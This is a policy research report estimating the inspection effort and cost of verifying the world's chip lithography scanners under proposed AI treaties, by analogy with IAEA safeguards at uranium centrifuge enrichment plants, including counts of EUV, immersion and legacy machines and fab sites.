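# The inspection effort and cost of safeguarding the world's chip lithography machines, estimated from IAEA practice at uranium enrichment plants

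## Why scanners might be inspected, and why enrichment plants are the comparison

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto silicon to make computer chips. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, so several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit or track chip production. Some of these agreements would put inspectors inside chip factories. No such treaty or inspectorate exists. The nearest working model is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a set of inspections, measurements and record checks meant to detect the misuse of declared nuclear facilities or materials. Among the plants the IAEA inspects, those that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges have the most in common with chip factories, so their inspection is a starting point for estimating how many inspectors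 a chip treaty would need and what they would cost.

### What a scanner does

A chip starts as a small patch of a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. In a chip factory, or fab, dozens of kinds of machine add material to the wafer and remove it over hundreds of steps. The scanner marks where material should stay. Another machine first coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. The scanner then shines light onto a mask, a plate carrying the pattern of one layer, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto a small field of the wafer. The mask and wafer move together past a slit of light, then the wafer shifts to the next field and the process repeats. Once the pattern covers the wafer, chemicals develop the film and etching tools cut the pattern into the layer beneath. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. Steppers are simpler machines that expose a whole field in one flash,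 and an inspector would count them along with the scanners.

How fine a pattern the machine can print depends mainly on the light. Optical engineers write the limit as

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where half-pitch is half the spacing between neighbouring lines in the densest printable pattern, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ is a factor for the quality of the process. For a single exposure k₁ cannot fall below 0.25, and that sets a floor for each type of machine.

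Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With the common aperture of 0.33, the lower limit on feature size is about 10 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives prices of up to nearly $400 million each.

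Immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) scanners are the previous generation. They use 193-nanometre light and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, which gives a resolution limit of about 36 nanometres. Without it, 193-nanometre machines have a limit of about 52 nanometres. These dry machines and even older ones that use the 365-nanometre "i-line" of mercury lamps are the industry's legacy tools, suitable for older chips and the less demanding layers of new ones.

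A treaty could not rely on the gap between 36 and 10 nanometres to separate the machines. A fab can split one dense pattern across several exposures and print each part with an immersion machine, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. Chinese fabs, which export controls have kept from buying EUV machines, do this. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) judged in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred DUV machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end AI chips in 2026. AI chips therefore need either EUV or repeated immersion exposures for their finest layers, and legacy tools cannot replace either. Inspection is harder because all three kinds of machine often share a building and work on the same wafer.

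### The proposals that would create the task

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and a Coalition Technical Body would carry it out. In this report, "compute agency" means any international body that would verify limits on AI chips and on the machines that make them.

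Under Article VI of the draft, the agency would coordinate monitoring of every facility "producing or potentially producing AI chips", from the fabrication of processors and memory through testing and packaging, and would track each new AI chip until it reached a declared data centre. Production of AI chips would stop wherever monitoring proved infeasible. The agency would also oversee the closure or conversion of monitored plants. The treaty's Executive Council could cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, so that no country built up enough capacity to race ahead after leaving the treaty.

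The draft treaty controls chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips between member states carry a presumption of approval, while any transfer of the equipment that makes them needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues attribute the difference to lifespan. A chip is useful for a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, equipped its fabs and then withdrew could keep making chips for many more. The draft explicitly defines this equipment to include lithography, so the agency would need a list of scanners and some way of checking it, though the draft never describes a scanner inspection.

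The draft leaves open how long the list would be, and much of the cost depends on its length. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring might begin with memory, processors, packaging and "key inputs such as EUV lithography machines", which would mean a small number of sites. Read literally, though, the definition covers equipment used to fabricate AI chips, including an old i-line machine that prints one coarse layer of an AI chip. The phrase "potentially producing" also covers an immersion fab that today makes only phone processors. The draft leaves both the definitions and the methods of monitoring to unwritten annexes.

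As a fallback, the same commentary considers banning all new AI chips if smuggling proves impossible to stop. Scanners would then matter more, because there would be no legal AI chips to track from the factory and inspectors would have to verify that fabs weren't making any.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, go further and propose physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, with cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. The inspectors would check that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and think that tracking critical components such as EUV machines could prevent covert production for years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that independent laboratories could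 take finished chips apart to see whether they embody forbidden research.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found fab inspections in only three. They list the MIRI draft under tracking of chip production instead, which is a fair reading of the text without its annexes. They argue that secret fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex, but that this protection weakens as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. They suggest that tracking the manufacturing equipment would then strengthen the controls on fabs.

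None of these proposals appears to estimate what inspecting fabs would cost. The MIRI draft would fund its agency through assessed contributions from member states but names no sum. Scher and Thiergart grade their mechanisms by feasibility and years of development. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, leaving aside commercial and legal friction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of fabs and data centres as deployable now, and lists its labour intensity as the limitation. The amount of labour required is an open question worth settling before any negotiation starts. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats restraint of AI as an option that governments may want later but could lose before then, for instance if chip production spread to many more factories and suppliers.

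### An ordinary year at a centrifuge plant

The IAEA promotes the civil use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material.

A centrifuge plant enriches uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs roughly 90 per cent. The plant feeds uranium hexafluoride, a gas when warm, into fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so the operator links many of them into cascades. Inspectors watch for three kinds of cheating: enriching beyond the declared level, removing declared uranium, and running undeclared uranium through the plant.

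Most of their work concerns the steel cylinders in which the uranium arrives and leaves. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports that the state has sent to Vienna. They weigh cylinders, measure enrichment through the steel with radiation detectors, and take samples for laboratory analysis. They check seals and camera recordings. About once a year the operator draws up a complete inventory, which the inspectors verify, and the IAEA then strikes a balance:

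material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

The result should be zero, give or take the error of the measurements. A larger gap calls for an explanation.

Inspectors cannot tell from the balance how the operator has connected the centrifuges, so they must enter the cascade hall. At plants under the usual arrangement, they may do so within two hours of asking, a limited number of times a year. This is called unannounced cascade access (formally, limited-frequency unannounced access). They look for changes in the pipework and wipe surfaces for uranium particles, since even a short run at high enrichment leaves traces.

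The IAEA measures this effort in person-days of inspection, or PDIs. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a PDI as a day on which a single inspector has access to a facility, for no more than eight hours in total. A one-hour visit counts as a full PDI, and two inspectors at a plant for three days use six. The unit has a legal definition because safeguards agreements limit the PDIs that the IAEA may use at each facility in a year.

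The PDI leaves out much of the cost of an inspection. It does not count the flight to the plant, the rest day after the flight, the laboratory's work on the samples, or the weeks that analysts in Vienna spend on the results. The IAEA measures time away from headquarters separately, in calendar-days in the field for verification, which include travel and rest as well as days of work. A person-year of inspection nominally equals 300 PDIs, but a year has only 261 weekdays, and inspectors take some of those as leave. Dividing an inspector's annual cost by 300 therefore underestimates the cost of a working day.

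### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Few companies can build enrichment centrifuges or advanced lithography scanners. Urenco and Orano, the two large enrichment companies of western Europe, get their centrifuges from a single joint venture. ASML alone makes EUV scanners, and only Nikon competes with it in immersion machines. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Ball (2025) described near-monopolies among the allied suppliers of some chipmaking equipment. With so few makers, an agency can more easily compare what the suppliers shipped with what the fabs declare.

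Both machines are also dual-use. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) noted that the DUV scanners that print chips for phones and electric cars can also print chips for AI. An inspector therefore cannot treat the presence of either machine alone as evidence of a violation.

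Secrecy is a third similarity, and it may affect the cost most. States classify centrifuge designs, and operators do not want foreign officials studying their cascades. Fabs guard their process recipes and their customers' designs just as closely. Over decades, the IAEA has worked out compromises such as managed access, which lets a state shield sensitive or proprietary information as long as inspectors can still reach their conclusion. For chips, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data, because the industry is so opaque. Many enrichment plants, like fabs, are also businesses with delivery dates, so their operators care how many staff hours an inspection takes.

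Some critics reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI". In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reports that they usually point to differences in the technology, in enforcement and in the role of states. Krawec takes no side and examines 24 IAEA tools one at a time. One of them, the itemised inventory that nuclear plants must submit, could be adapted to list the hardware in a data centre, but she rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body exists to demand it. A cost estimate can avoid most of this dispute, since it requires only that a day of inspection in a fab resemble one at a centrifuge plant, whether or not an AI treaty would work as the nuclear one does or anyone would sign it.

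The comparison's main weakness is that scanners have no equivalent of the material balance. At an enrichment plant, inspectors measure material and calculate a balance that should be zero. A scanner stays in place and consumes nothing that an inspector could weigh to learn what it printed. The agency must instead check whether the declared machine is there, how it is used, and whether there are others.

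Checking that a scanner is present is probably the easier of the two tasks, and easier than any check at an enrichment plant, because an EUV scanner weighs well over a hundred tonnes and carries a serial number. Scanner inspections may follow a pattern similar to the one Harack, Trager and colleagues expect for data centre equipment in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Inspectors there might work intensively at the start and return later only for hardware changes, random checks or when someone raises a suspicion.

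Checking how scanners are used is harder than counting them. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track that carries wafers from one to the other. US rules treat the fabs as separate, so the one that makes advanced chips faces restrictions, while the other may import dual-use tools because it runs only "legacy" processes. An inspector could account for every scanner in the second fab and still not know whether they were working on AI chips for the first. Finding out would require machine logs, masks, wafer records or sample chips, which are the things a chipmaker least wants to show. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the visit to the cascade hall, where inspectors also judge how the operator has set up the machines, but that visit is only part of the inspection work at a centrifuge plant. Enrichment figures may therefore overstate the labour of counting scanners and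 understate the labour of establishing what they print. Which error is larger depends on what a treaty requires.

### The question as a formula

An estimate of the yearly cost of inspecting the world's scanners has to fill in five quantities:

**annual cost = sites × person-days per site × cost per person-day + equipment + headquarters**

Sites are the fabs that a treaty covers, and their number depends heavily on whether the treaty stops at EUV or also covers immersion and legacy tools. The formula counts sites rather than scanners because inspectors can check many machines in one visit. IAEA practice at centrifuge plants can inform the number of person-days per site. This number may vary, since a site with several very large fabs will take longer than a small legacy fab, and the product then becomes a sum over classes of site. Cost per person-day covers the inspector's pay and travel, and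 it must use the same kind of day as the previous term, either PDIs or calendar-days in the field. Equipment means cameras, seals, sensors and their upkeep. Headquarters means the analysts, lawyers, laboratories and managers who support the inspectors. Some published figures for the cost of an inspection day already include a share of equipment and headquarters costs, and adding that share again would count it twice. Errors in the first three terms multiply, so if the estimates of sites and days per site are each off by a factor of two, the estimated cost of the inspectors can be off by a factor of four.

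## How many scanners and fabs there are

Companies publish what machines they sell more readily than where those machines are installed, so a count of sites has to start from a count of machines. The best evidence is ASML's accounts, which cover every EUV scanner, most immersion machines and at least about half of the legacy machines. There is less data on machines from Nikon, Canon and the Chinese makers, and less still on individual fabs. The estimates are therefore rougher for old machines than for new ones, and rougher for fabs than for machines.

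### What ASML sells in a year

ASML sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. Of these, 300 were new and 27 were used (ASML, 2026). The headline figure in ASML's *2025 Annual Report* is 535 systems sold, but this includes 208 metrology and inspection systems, which measure wafers and look for defects and print nothing. An inspectorate should use the lower figure, because counting all 535 as lithography machines would overstate the year's sales by more than 60 per cent.

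ASML (2025) breaks down its sales by light source in the notes to its accounts. The notes confirm the 131 immersion machines that the trade press reported for 2025, as well as the 48 EUV machines. Of the EUV machines, 44 were the standard type and four were the new "High NA" type, which prints finer patterns because it has a wider aperture (0.55).

| ASML sales (units) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
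| EUV | 53 | 44 | 48 |
| Immersion DUV | 125 | 129 | 131 |
| Legacy tools | 271 | 245 | 148 |
| **All lithography** | **449** | **418** | **327** |
| Metrology and inspection | 151 | 165 | 208 |
| **Headline total** | **600** | **583** | **535** |

Legacy tools account for the whole decline in sales since 2023. Most of it came from KrF machines, dry scanners that use 248-nanometre light, whose sales fell from 184 to 78. Sales of immersion machines, which matter more to an AI treaty, rose slightly.

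A sale in these accounts means booked revenue, which can lag behind delivery. In 2022 ASML shipped 54 EUV machines but booked revenue on only 40, because it had shipped some before completing the usual factory tests. ASML's *Q4 2022 financial results* explain that revenue from these fast shipments is booked only after the customer formally accepts the machine. The gap closes over a few years, but an inspector comparing one year's accounts with the installed machines could find a discrepancy of 14 scanners even if no one had cheated.

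### How many machines are in service

ASML put its installed base, meaning the machines in customers' hands, at more than 6,000 systems in November 2024, including more than 1,300 immersion machines. These figures come from Boom (2024), *DUV 產品和商業機會*, the Chinese version of an investor presentation by the head of ASML's DUV business. ASML's *Strategic report* estimates that about 95 per cent of the systems sold in the last 30 years are still in use.

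Bringing the figure up to date is therefore mostly addition. ASML sold 119 new machines in the last quarter of 2024, according to ASML's *Q4 2024 financial results*, and roughly half of those would have come after Boom's presentation. Used machines stay out of the sum because the base already includes them:

6,000 + 60 (rest of 2024) + 300 (2025) ≈ 6,360 at the end of 2025

One slide in the presentation gives 6,000 as the number of machines delivered since the company began, while another gives it as the number installed. If the figure is for deliveries and 5 per cent of those machines have gone out of service, the total falls to about 6,000. Boom's figure was "more than" 6,000, so the total could also be higher.

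The same method gives about 1,450 immersion machines at the end of 2025, made up of the original 1,300, the 131 sold that year and perhaps 15 from the end of 2024.

For EUV the total has to come from yearly sales. ASML shipped its hundredth EUV machine in late 2020. For 2021 there is only an indirect figure. EUV revenue rose by 12 per cent in 2022 to €7 billion, which implies about €6.25 billion the year before. At the 2022 average of €175 million a machine, that would have bought 36, and a few more if the older models were cheaper, so 40 is a reasonable guess. The sum is then:

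100 (to 2020) + 40 (2021) + 40 (2022) + 53 (2023) + 44 (2024) + 48 (2025) = 325

Some of the first hundred were early models that may no longer run, so the working number could be nearer 300.

Subtracting EUV and immersion machines from ASML's total leaves about 4,600 legacy tools, many of them very old. ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* counts about 1,800 machines of the PAS 5500 series, a design from the early 1990s, still in use in fabs. ASML intends to keep them running until at least 2035, so inspectors under a treaty that covered legacy tools could not wait for them to wear out.

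The advanced classes are about to grow quickly. In July 2026 ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines that year. It plans to raise both figures by 30 per cent in 2027 and is looking into another 30 per cent in 2028. If it made both increases and sold every machine, the number of EUV machines would rise from 325 to about 585 in three years, and the number of ASML immersion machines from 1,450 to about 1,970. An agency that opened in 2029 would therefore have too few inspectors if its staffing were based on the 2025 numbers.

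### Nikon, Canon and the Chinese makers

Nikon's share of the immersion machines is fairly small. Boom credits ASML with 92 per cent of the immersion capacity that fabs have added. If Nikon supplied the rest, with machines as fast as ASML's, it would have about 8/92 × 1,300, or 113, machines in fabs. The number would be higher if Nikon's machines were slower or if some were from before the period Boom describes. A range of 100 to 300 seems safe.

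Legacy tools are much harder to count. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts ASML's share of the whole lithography market at about 83 per cent. Market share usually refers to revenue, and EUV inflates ASML's share because one standard EUV scanner brings in about as much as 40 of its i-line machines. If ASML also had 83 per cent of the machines in service, the other makers would have about 1,300, some 1,200 of them legacy tools, but these figures are probably too low.

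An estimate based on revenue gives a very different answer. ASML sold €23.6 billion of lithography machines in 2025, so a 17 per cent share for all other makers would be worth about €4.8 billion. That would buy nearly 380 machines at ASML's average KrF price of €12.8 million, or about 850 at its i-line price. Nikon's immersion machines must account for part of the money, so the true number is lower, but the other makers could easily have sold more legacy tools that year than ASML's 148. Their stock in service might then be as large as ASML's 4,600. Estimates for all legacy tools therefore range from about 5,500 to about 10,000. The low estimate also subtracts 300 ASML machines that have gone out of service, and the high one adds sales in 2026.

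China's own production is the hardest part of the count for outsiders to see. The main Chinese maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, has concentrated on legacy tools, and a few hundred more of those would be small compared with the width of the estimated range. An undeclared immersion or EUV machine would matter far more. ASML needs a Dutch export licence for every immersion machine it sends to China, so the Dutch government has a record of each one, but there is no such record abroad of a machine that a Chinese company builds for a Chinese fab.

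### Where the machines stand

ASML reports its sales by country but not by fab. From 2023 to 2025, China, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States together accounted for 92 per cent of its revenue, with China the largest at 30 per cent. China's share fell from 36 per cent in 2024 to 29 per cent in 2025. China probably has a larger share of the machines than of the revenue, because it cannot buy EUV scanners and buys cheaper models instead. Four customers provided 61 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025.

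EUV machines are installed, or being installed, at around 20 sites, judging by the plants that chipmakers have announced. The count could be anywhere from 15 to 25, depending on how one treats neighbouring buildings and unfinished fabs. TSMC has about five of these campuses, Samsung and Intel about three each, SK hynix and Micron two or three each, and the Japanese newcomer Rapidus one. The rest are research centres such as imec in Belgium. The total fits Scher and Thiergart's estimate that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. The average would be about 16 EUV machines per campus, with far more at the largest.

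The number of scanners in a large fab depends on its output:

**machines = wafers per day × exposures per wafer ÷ exposures per machine per day**

A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, or about 3,300 a day, would need 55 lithography machines if each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, 30 immersion exposures and 25 on legacy tools. Boom gives about 5,000 wafers a day for a high-end immersion machine and 5,200 for a recent KrF machine. The current EUV model can process 220 wafers an hour, or about 3,500 a day if it loses a third of its time. At these rates, the fab needs 19 EUV machines, 20 immersion machines and 16 legacy tools. Real fabs also keep slower machines and some spare capacity, so 50 to 100 is a fair range, and a megafab with several such buildings could hold 150 to 300.

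Immersion machines are spread more widely than EUV machines, across memory plants, older logic fabs and most of China's advanced production. There are between 1,500 and 1,900 of them, including Nikon's machines and ASML's output for 2026. If the average site has 15 to 20, there are between 75 and 130 sites. About 20 of these also have EUV machines. The average is an assumption, chosen to fall between the hundred or more machines at a megafab and the handful at an older fab.

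Many more fabs have only legacy tools. They make power electronics, sensors and simple controllers, often on wafers of 200 millimetres or less, whereas advanced fabs use 300. If the advanced sites have four legacy tools for every five immersion machines, as in the fab above, they account for 1,200 to 1,500 of the legacy total. The remaining 4,300 to 8,500 tools, at about 15 per site, would fill roughly 300 to 600 fabs. University cleanrooms with one or two old steppers would add more sites, as would packaging plants, since ASML has begun selling a large-field i-line scanner, the XT:260, for joining chips together after the wafer is finished.

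### What the counts miss

Second-hand trade is the largest gap. The 27 used machines of 2025 are only those that ASML resold, and owners also sell directly to each other. ASML sometimes upgrades an old machine to a newer model or converts it to a different wavelength, according to its *Three decades of PAS 5500*, and since 2009 it has built every "new" PAS 5500 around the core of an old one. An agency that identified machines by model name could count one twice or lose track of it, so it would have to list them by the serial number of the core.

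Some machines are in storage. ASML reports that its inventory grew in 2025 partly because it bought back more systems from customers. It also occasionally invoices a customer for a finished machine but keeps it until the customer wants delivery, so a scanner can count as sold before it leaves ASML. Conversely, some of the machines ASML lends to fabs for evaluation remain its property while they are there.

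Research machines make the EUV count especially unclear. All four High NA machines in ASML's 2025 sales went to customers' research sites, and ASML keeps prototypes that it may later rework and sell. A research scanner can print working chips, though in small numbers, so a treaty's drafters would have to decide whether to list it.

These gaps create more uncertainty about the number of legacy fabs, where the high estimate is twice the low one, than about the number of EUV sites. The number of sites to inspect depends more on which machines a treaty covers than on any of these gaps. Extending a treaty from EUV to immersion machines multiplies the number of sites by about five, and adding legacy tools multiplies it by about five again. The table lists each site once, under the most advanced machine it holds.

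| Class | Tools, low | Tools, high | Sites, low | Sites, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 300 | 400 | 15 | 25 |
| Immersion DUV (sites without EUV) | 1,500 | 1,900 | 55 | 110 |
| Legacy tools (sites with nothing newer) | 5,500 | 10,000 | 300 | 600 |
| **All scanners** | **7,300** | **12,300** | **370** | **735** |

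## Inspector days planned for a centrifuge plant

The IAEA does not publish how many days its inspectors spend at each enrichment plant. Under rules that date back at least to *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), it keeps what it learns from inspections confidential, apart from summary lists and anything else that its Board and the states concerned agree to release. An outsider has to estimate the number from how often inspectors visit, how many days planners allow, and how many days a safeguards agreement permits. For a plant at the small end of the commercial range, planners have allowed about 80 to 120 person-days of inspection (PDI) a year. The permitted maximum is higher, and exceeds 1,700 for the largest plants.

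### How often inspectors visit

Until the mid-1980s, IAEA inspectors worked only outside the cascade halls, because states wanted to keep their centrifuge designs secret. From there, they could not see whether the operator had rearranged the pipes. An operator can make highly enriched uranium by sending the gas through more stages in series, with fewer centrifuges side by side, or by running the same batch through the cascade several times.

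One option was to keep inspectors out of the hall permanently and monitor everything that crossed its walls. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets a state request such a closed area around a commercially sensitive process. However, in *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, the IAEA (1985) expected that monitoring the perimeter would require a complex, costly and intrusive system of seals and cameras. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disputes over access to sensitive areas delayed agreement on a standard approach for more than a decade.

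The project in Walker's title, which began in November 1980, ended the dispute. It brought together the United States, Japan, Australia, the three countries behind Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. In March 1983 they agreed on unannounced cascade access, which gives the operator two hours to let inspectors into the hall, whether they are already at the plant for a routine visit or have arrived by surprise. An operator can cover secret equipment in two hours but would struggle to rebuild a cascade. The model agreement normally requires a week's notice for routine inspections at plants that enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent, although it lets the IAEA make some visits unannounced.

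The project also set visit frequencies for plants with capacities up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. Separative work measures how much a plant separates light uranium from heavy, and one tonne yields about 0.23 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 per cent. The participants expected 12 to 15 routine visits a year outside the cascade halls and 4 to 12 inside them. A plant needs more hall visits the faster its operator could rearrange the cascades and produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon.

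By 2006 inspectors were visiting these plants up to 17 to 21 times a year. The count comes from *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, by Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) of Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that advises on safeguards. They listed one annual inventory, 11 monthly checks and 6 to 10 separate visits to the cascade halls. These add up to 18 to 22, so they may have counted two of the visits as one.

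The number of visits is only a rough measure of the labour because visits vary widely in length. Boyer and colleagues assumed that the annual inventory takes two weeks, whereas an inspector can look over the cascade hall in a day.

### How many days planners allow

The IAEA's 1985 booklet includes a sample yearly plan for a centrifuge plant of up to 1,000 tonnes. The plan totals 116 person-days of inspection (PDI): 50 for the annual inventory, 54 for interim inspections and 12 for a dozen visits to the cascade halls, as if one inspector made each visit in a single day.

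Two other Brookhaven researchers arrived at a lower figure. Fishbone and Sanborn (1994), in *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff*, wanted to know how much work it would take to verify a treaty against making new uranium and plutonium for weapons, which they put at between 8,300 and 29,000 PDI a year in eight countries. For this they needed a standard value for each type of plant, and they calculated it as:

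**annual effort = annual inventory + (interim checks × PDI for each) + (flow checks × PDI for each)**

A flow check verifies the uranium that has entered or left the plant since the last visit. At a centrifuge plant they allowed 25 PDI for the inventory, 2 PDI for each of five interim checks and 4 PDI for each of 11 monthly flow checks:

25 + (5 × 2) + (11 × 4) = 79

The two plans are closer than their totals suggest.

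| PDI a year at a centrifuge plant | IAEA, 1985 | Fishbone and Sanborn, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual inventory | 50 | 25 |
| Interim and flow checks | 54 | 54 |
| Visits to cascade halls | 12 | no separate entry |
| **Total** | **116** | **79** |

Both estimates include 54 PDI for the checks between inventories. Fishbone and Sanborn may have left out the hall visits because an inspector can enter the hall on the same day as a monthly check without using another PDI. A dozen separate hall visits would raise their total to 91. The rest of the gap comes from the inventory. Over the 14 days that Boyer and colleagues assumed, two inspectors present every day would use 28 PDI, near the lower value, and four would use 56, near the higher one.

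Fishbone and Sanborn applied the same formula to other nuclear facilities. The results range from 1 PDI a year for a training reactor to 935 for a large reprocessing plant. The table shows some of them.

| Operating facility | Annual inventory | Interim checks | Flow checks | PDI a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water power reactor | 3 | 4 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 9 |
| Plant converting low-enriched uranium | 30 | none | 5 × 4 | 50 |
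| Centrifuge enrichment plant | 25 | 5 × 2 | 11 × 4 | 79 |
| Plant making low-enriched uranium fuel | 60 | none | 5 × 4 | 80 |
| Gaseous diffusion enrichment plant | 50 | 5 × 2 | 11 × 4 | 104 |
| Modern plant making plutonium fuel | 60 | 11 × 15 | 11 × 15 | 390 |
| Large reprocessing plant | 60 | 11 × 25 | 600 | 935 |

The reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, needs so many days because inspectors stay around the clock while it runs. Three shifts a day for 200 days add up to the 600 PDI in the table. A reactor needs few because its uranium is sealed inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. The other plants in the table handle uranium or plutonium as gas, powder or liquid, which inspectors must weigh and sample.

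Scanners are also items that an inspector can count. If a treaty required inspectors only to check that the declared machines were still in place, a fab might need about 9 PDI, as a reactor does. Checking what the machines print would be more like the work at an enrichment plant, since inspectors would have to compare records with a flow of wafers.

The purpose of the inspection affects the number of days even within one type of plant. Fishbone and Sanborn also considered a less intensive regime, in which inspectors at a centrifuge plant would verify its production and look for undeclared enrichment. They cut the inventory to 10 PDI and each flow check to 2, which brought the total down to 42. For a centrifuge plant that had shut down but could restart without extraordinary rebuilding, they allowed 16. They based these lower values on their own judgement, without records of inspections under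 such a regime. The values are still useful for a chip treaty, under which some fabs might close and inspectors would only need to check that they stayed closed.

An update two years later, also titled *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff* (Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues, 1996), expanded the list of facilities from about 650 to about 875 but kept the figure of 79 PDI for centrifuge plants, with the same breakdown. The update is not independent confirmation of the first report, because Sanborn was an author of both and the passage on centrifuge plants is the same in each.

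### How many days an agreement permits

States that accept safeguards also want a limit on them. The 1968 rules had capped the number of routine visits a year without capping their length. The model agreement that the IAEA uses under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, known as INFCIRC/153, caps the person-days instead. For an enrichment plant that goes no higher than 5 per cent, paragraph 80 of the agreement sets the maximum at a third of a "man-year" plus an allowance for the amount of uranium. At 300 days to the man-year, the formula is:

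**maximum PDI a year = 100 + 0.4 × E**

E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms, a unit that gives more weight to uranium closer to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne at 5 per cent counts as 1,000 × 0.05², or 2.5 effective kilograms. For natural uranium, the weight is multiplied by 0.0001. For tails, the leftover uranium that has lost much of its uranium-235, the factor is usually 0.00005, so a tonne counts as 0.05 effective kilograms.

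The flows needed for the calculation are in a paper from Los Alamos, another US national laboratory. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, modelled plants of three sizes that enrich natural uranium to 5 per cent and leave tails at 0.34 per cent. The plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes of separative work turns out 441,132 kilograms of product and 5,099,772 kilograms of tails a year:

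E = (441,132 × 0.0025) + (5,099,772 × 0.00005) = 1,103 + 255 = 1,358

maximum = 100 + 0.4 × 1,358 = 643 PDI a year

| Capacity (tonnes of separative work a year) | Product (tonnes) | Tails (tonnes) | E (effective kg) | Maximum PDI a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74 | 850 | 226 | 191 |
| 3,000 | 441 | 5,100 | 1,358 | 643 |
| 9,000 | 1,323 | 15,299 | 4,073 | 1,729 |

These results depend on how one reads the agreement, which defines throughput as the material transferred out of the facility each year. Many operators keep their tails on site for years, and without the tails the three maximums fall to 174, 541 and 1,423. The IAEA seems to have left tails out in 1985, when it gave a maximum of about 180 for its 1,000-tonne plant. Such a plant makes about 230 tonnes of uranium at 3 per cent, which is 207 effective kilograms and gives a maximum of 183. Stored tails could also raise the maximum,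 because they count towards the inventory. A 3,000-tonne plant with ten years of tails on site would hold about 2,550 effective kilograms of them, which would raise its maximum from 643 to 1,120.

The maximum also depends strongly on enrichment. If the IAEA's 1,000-tonne plant made uranium at 5 per cent instead of 3, its maximum would rise from 183 to about 247, even if it did no more separative work. Above 5 per cent a different formula applies, 30 × √E, with a floor of 450 PDI. A small plant's maximum could therefore more than double when it crossed 5 per cent. Chip treaty drafters might want to avoid such a jump between classes of fab, since it would give owners a reason to stay just below the threshold.

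The maximum covers only routine inspections. It does not include visits to verify a plant's design or the special inspections that the IAEA can request when it considers a state's information inadequate.

In practice, inspectors use far fewer days than the maximum. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum necessary, and the IAEA and the state negotiate a lower number for each facility. In 1982 the maximums for all safeguarded nuclear activities totaled about 43,000 days, and the IAEA and the states had agreed on about a quarter of that. But the 116 PDI in the IAEA's sample plan for a centrifuge plant are nearly two-thirds of the plant's maximum. At a 3,000-tonne plant, a quarter of the maximum would be about 160 PDI and two-thirds about 430, so the formula alone is not enough to estimate how much inspection a large plant needs.

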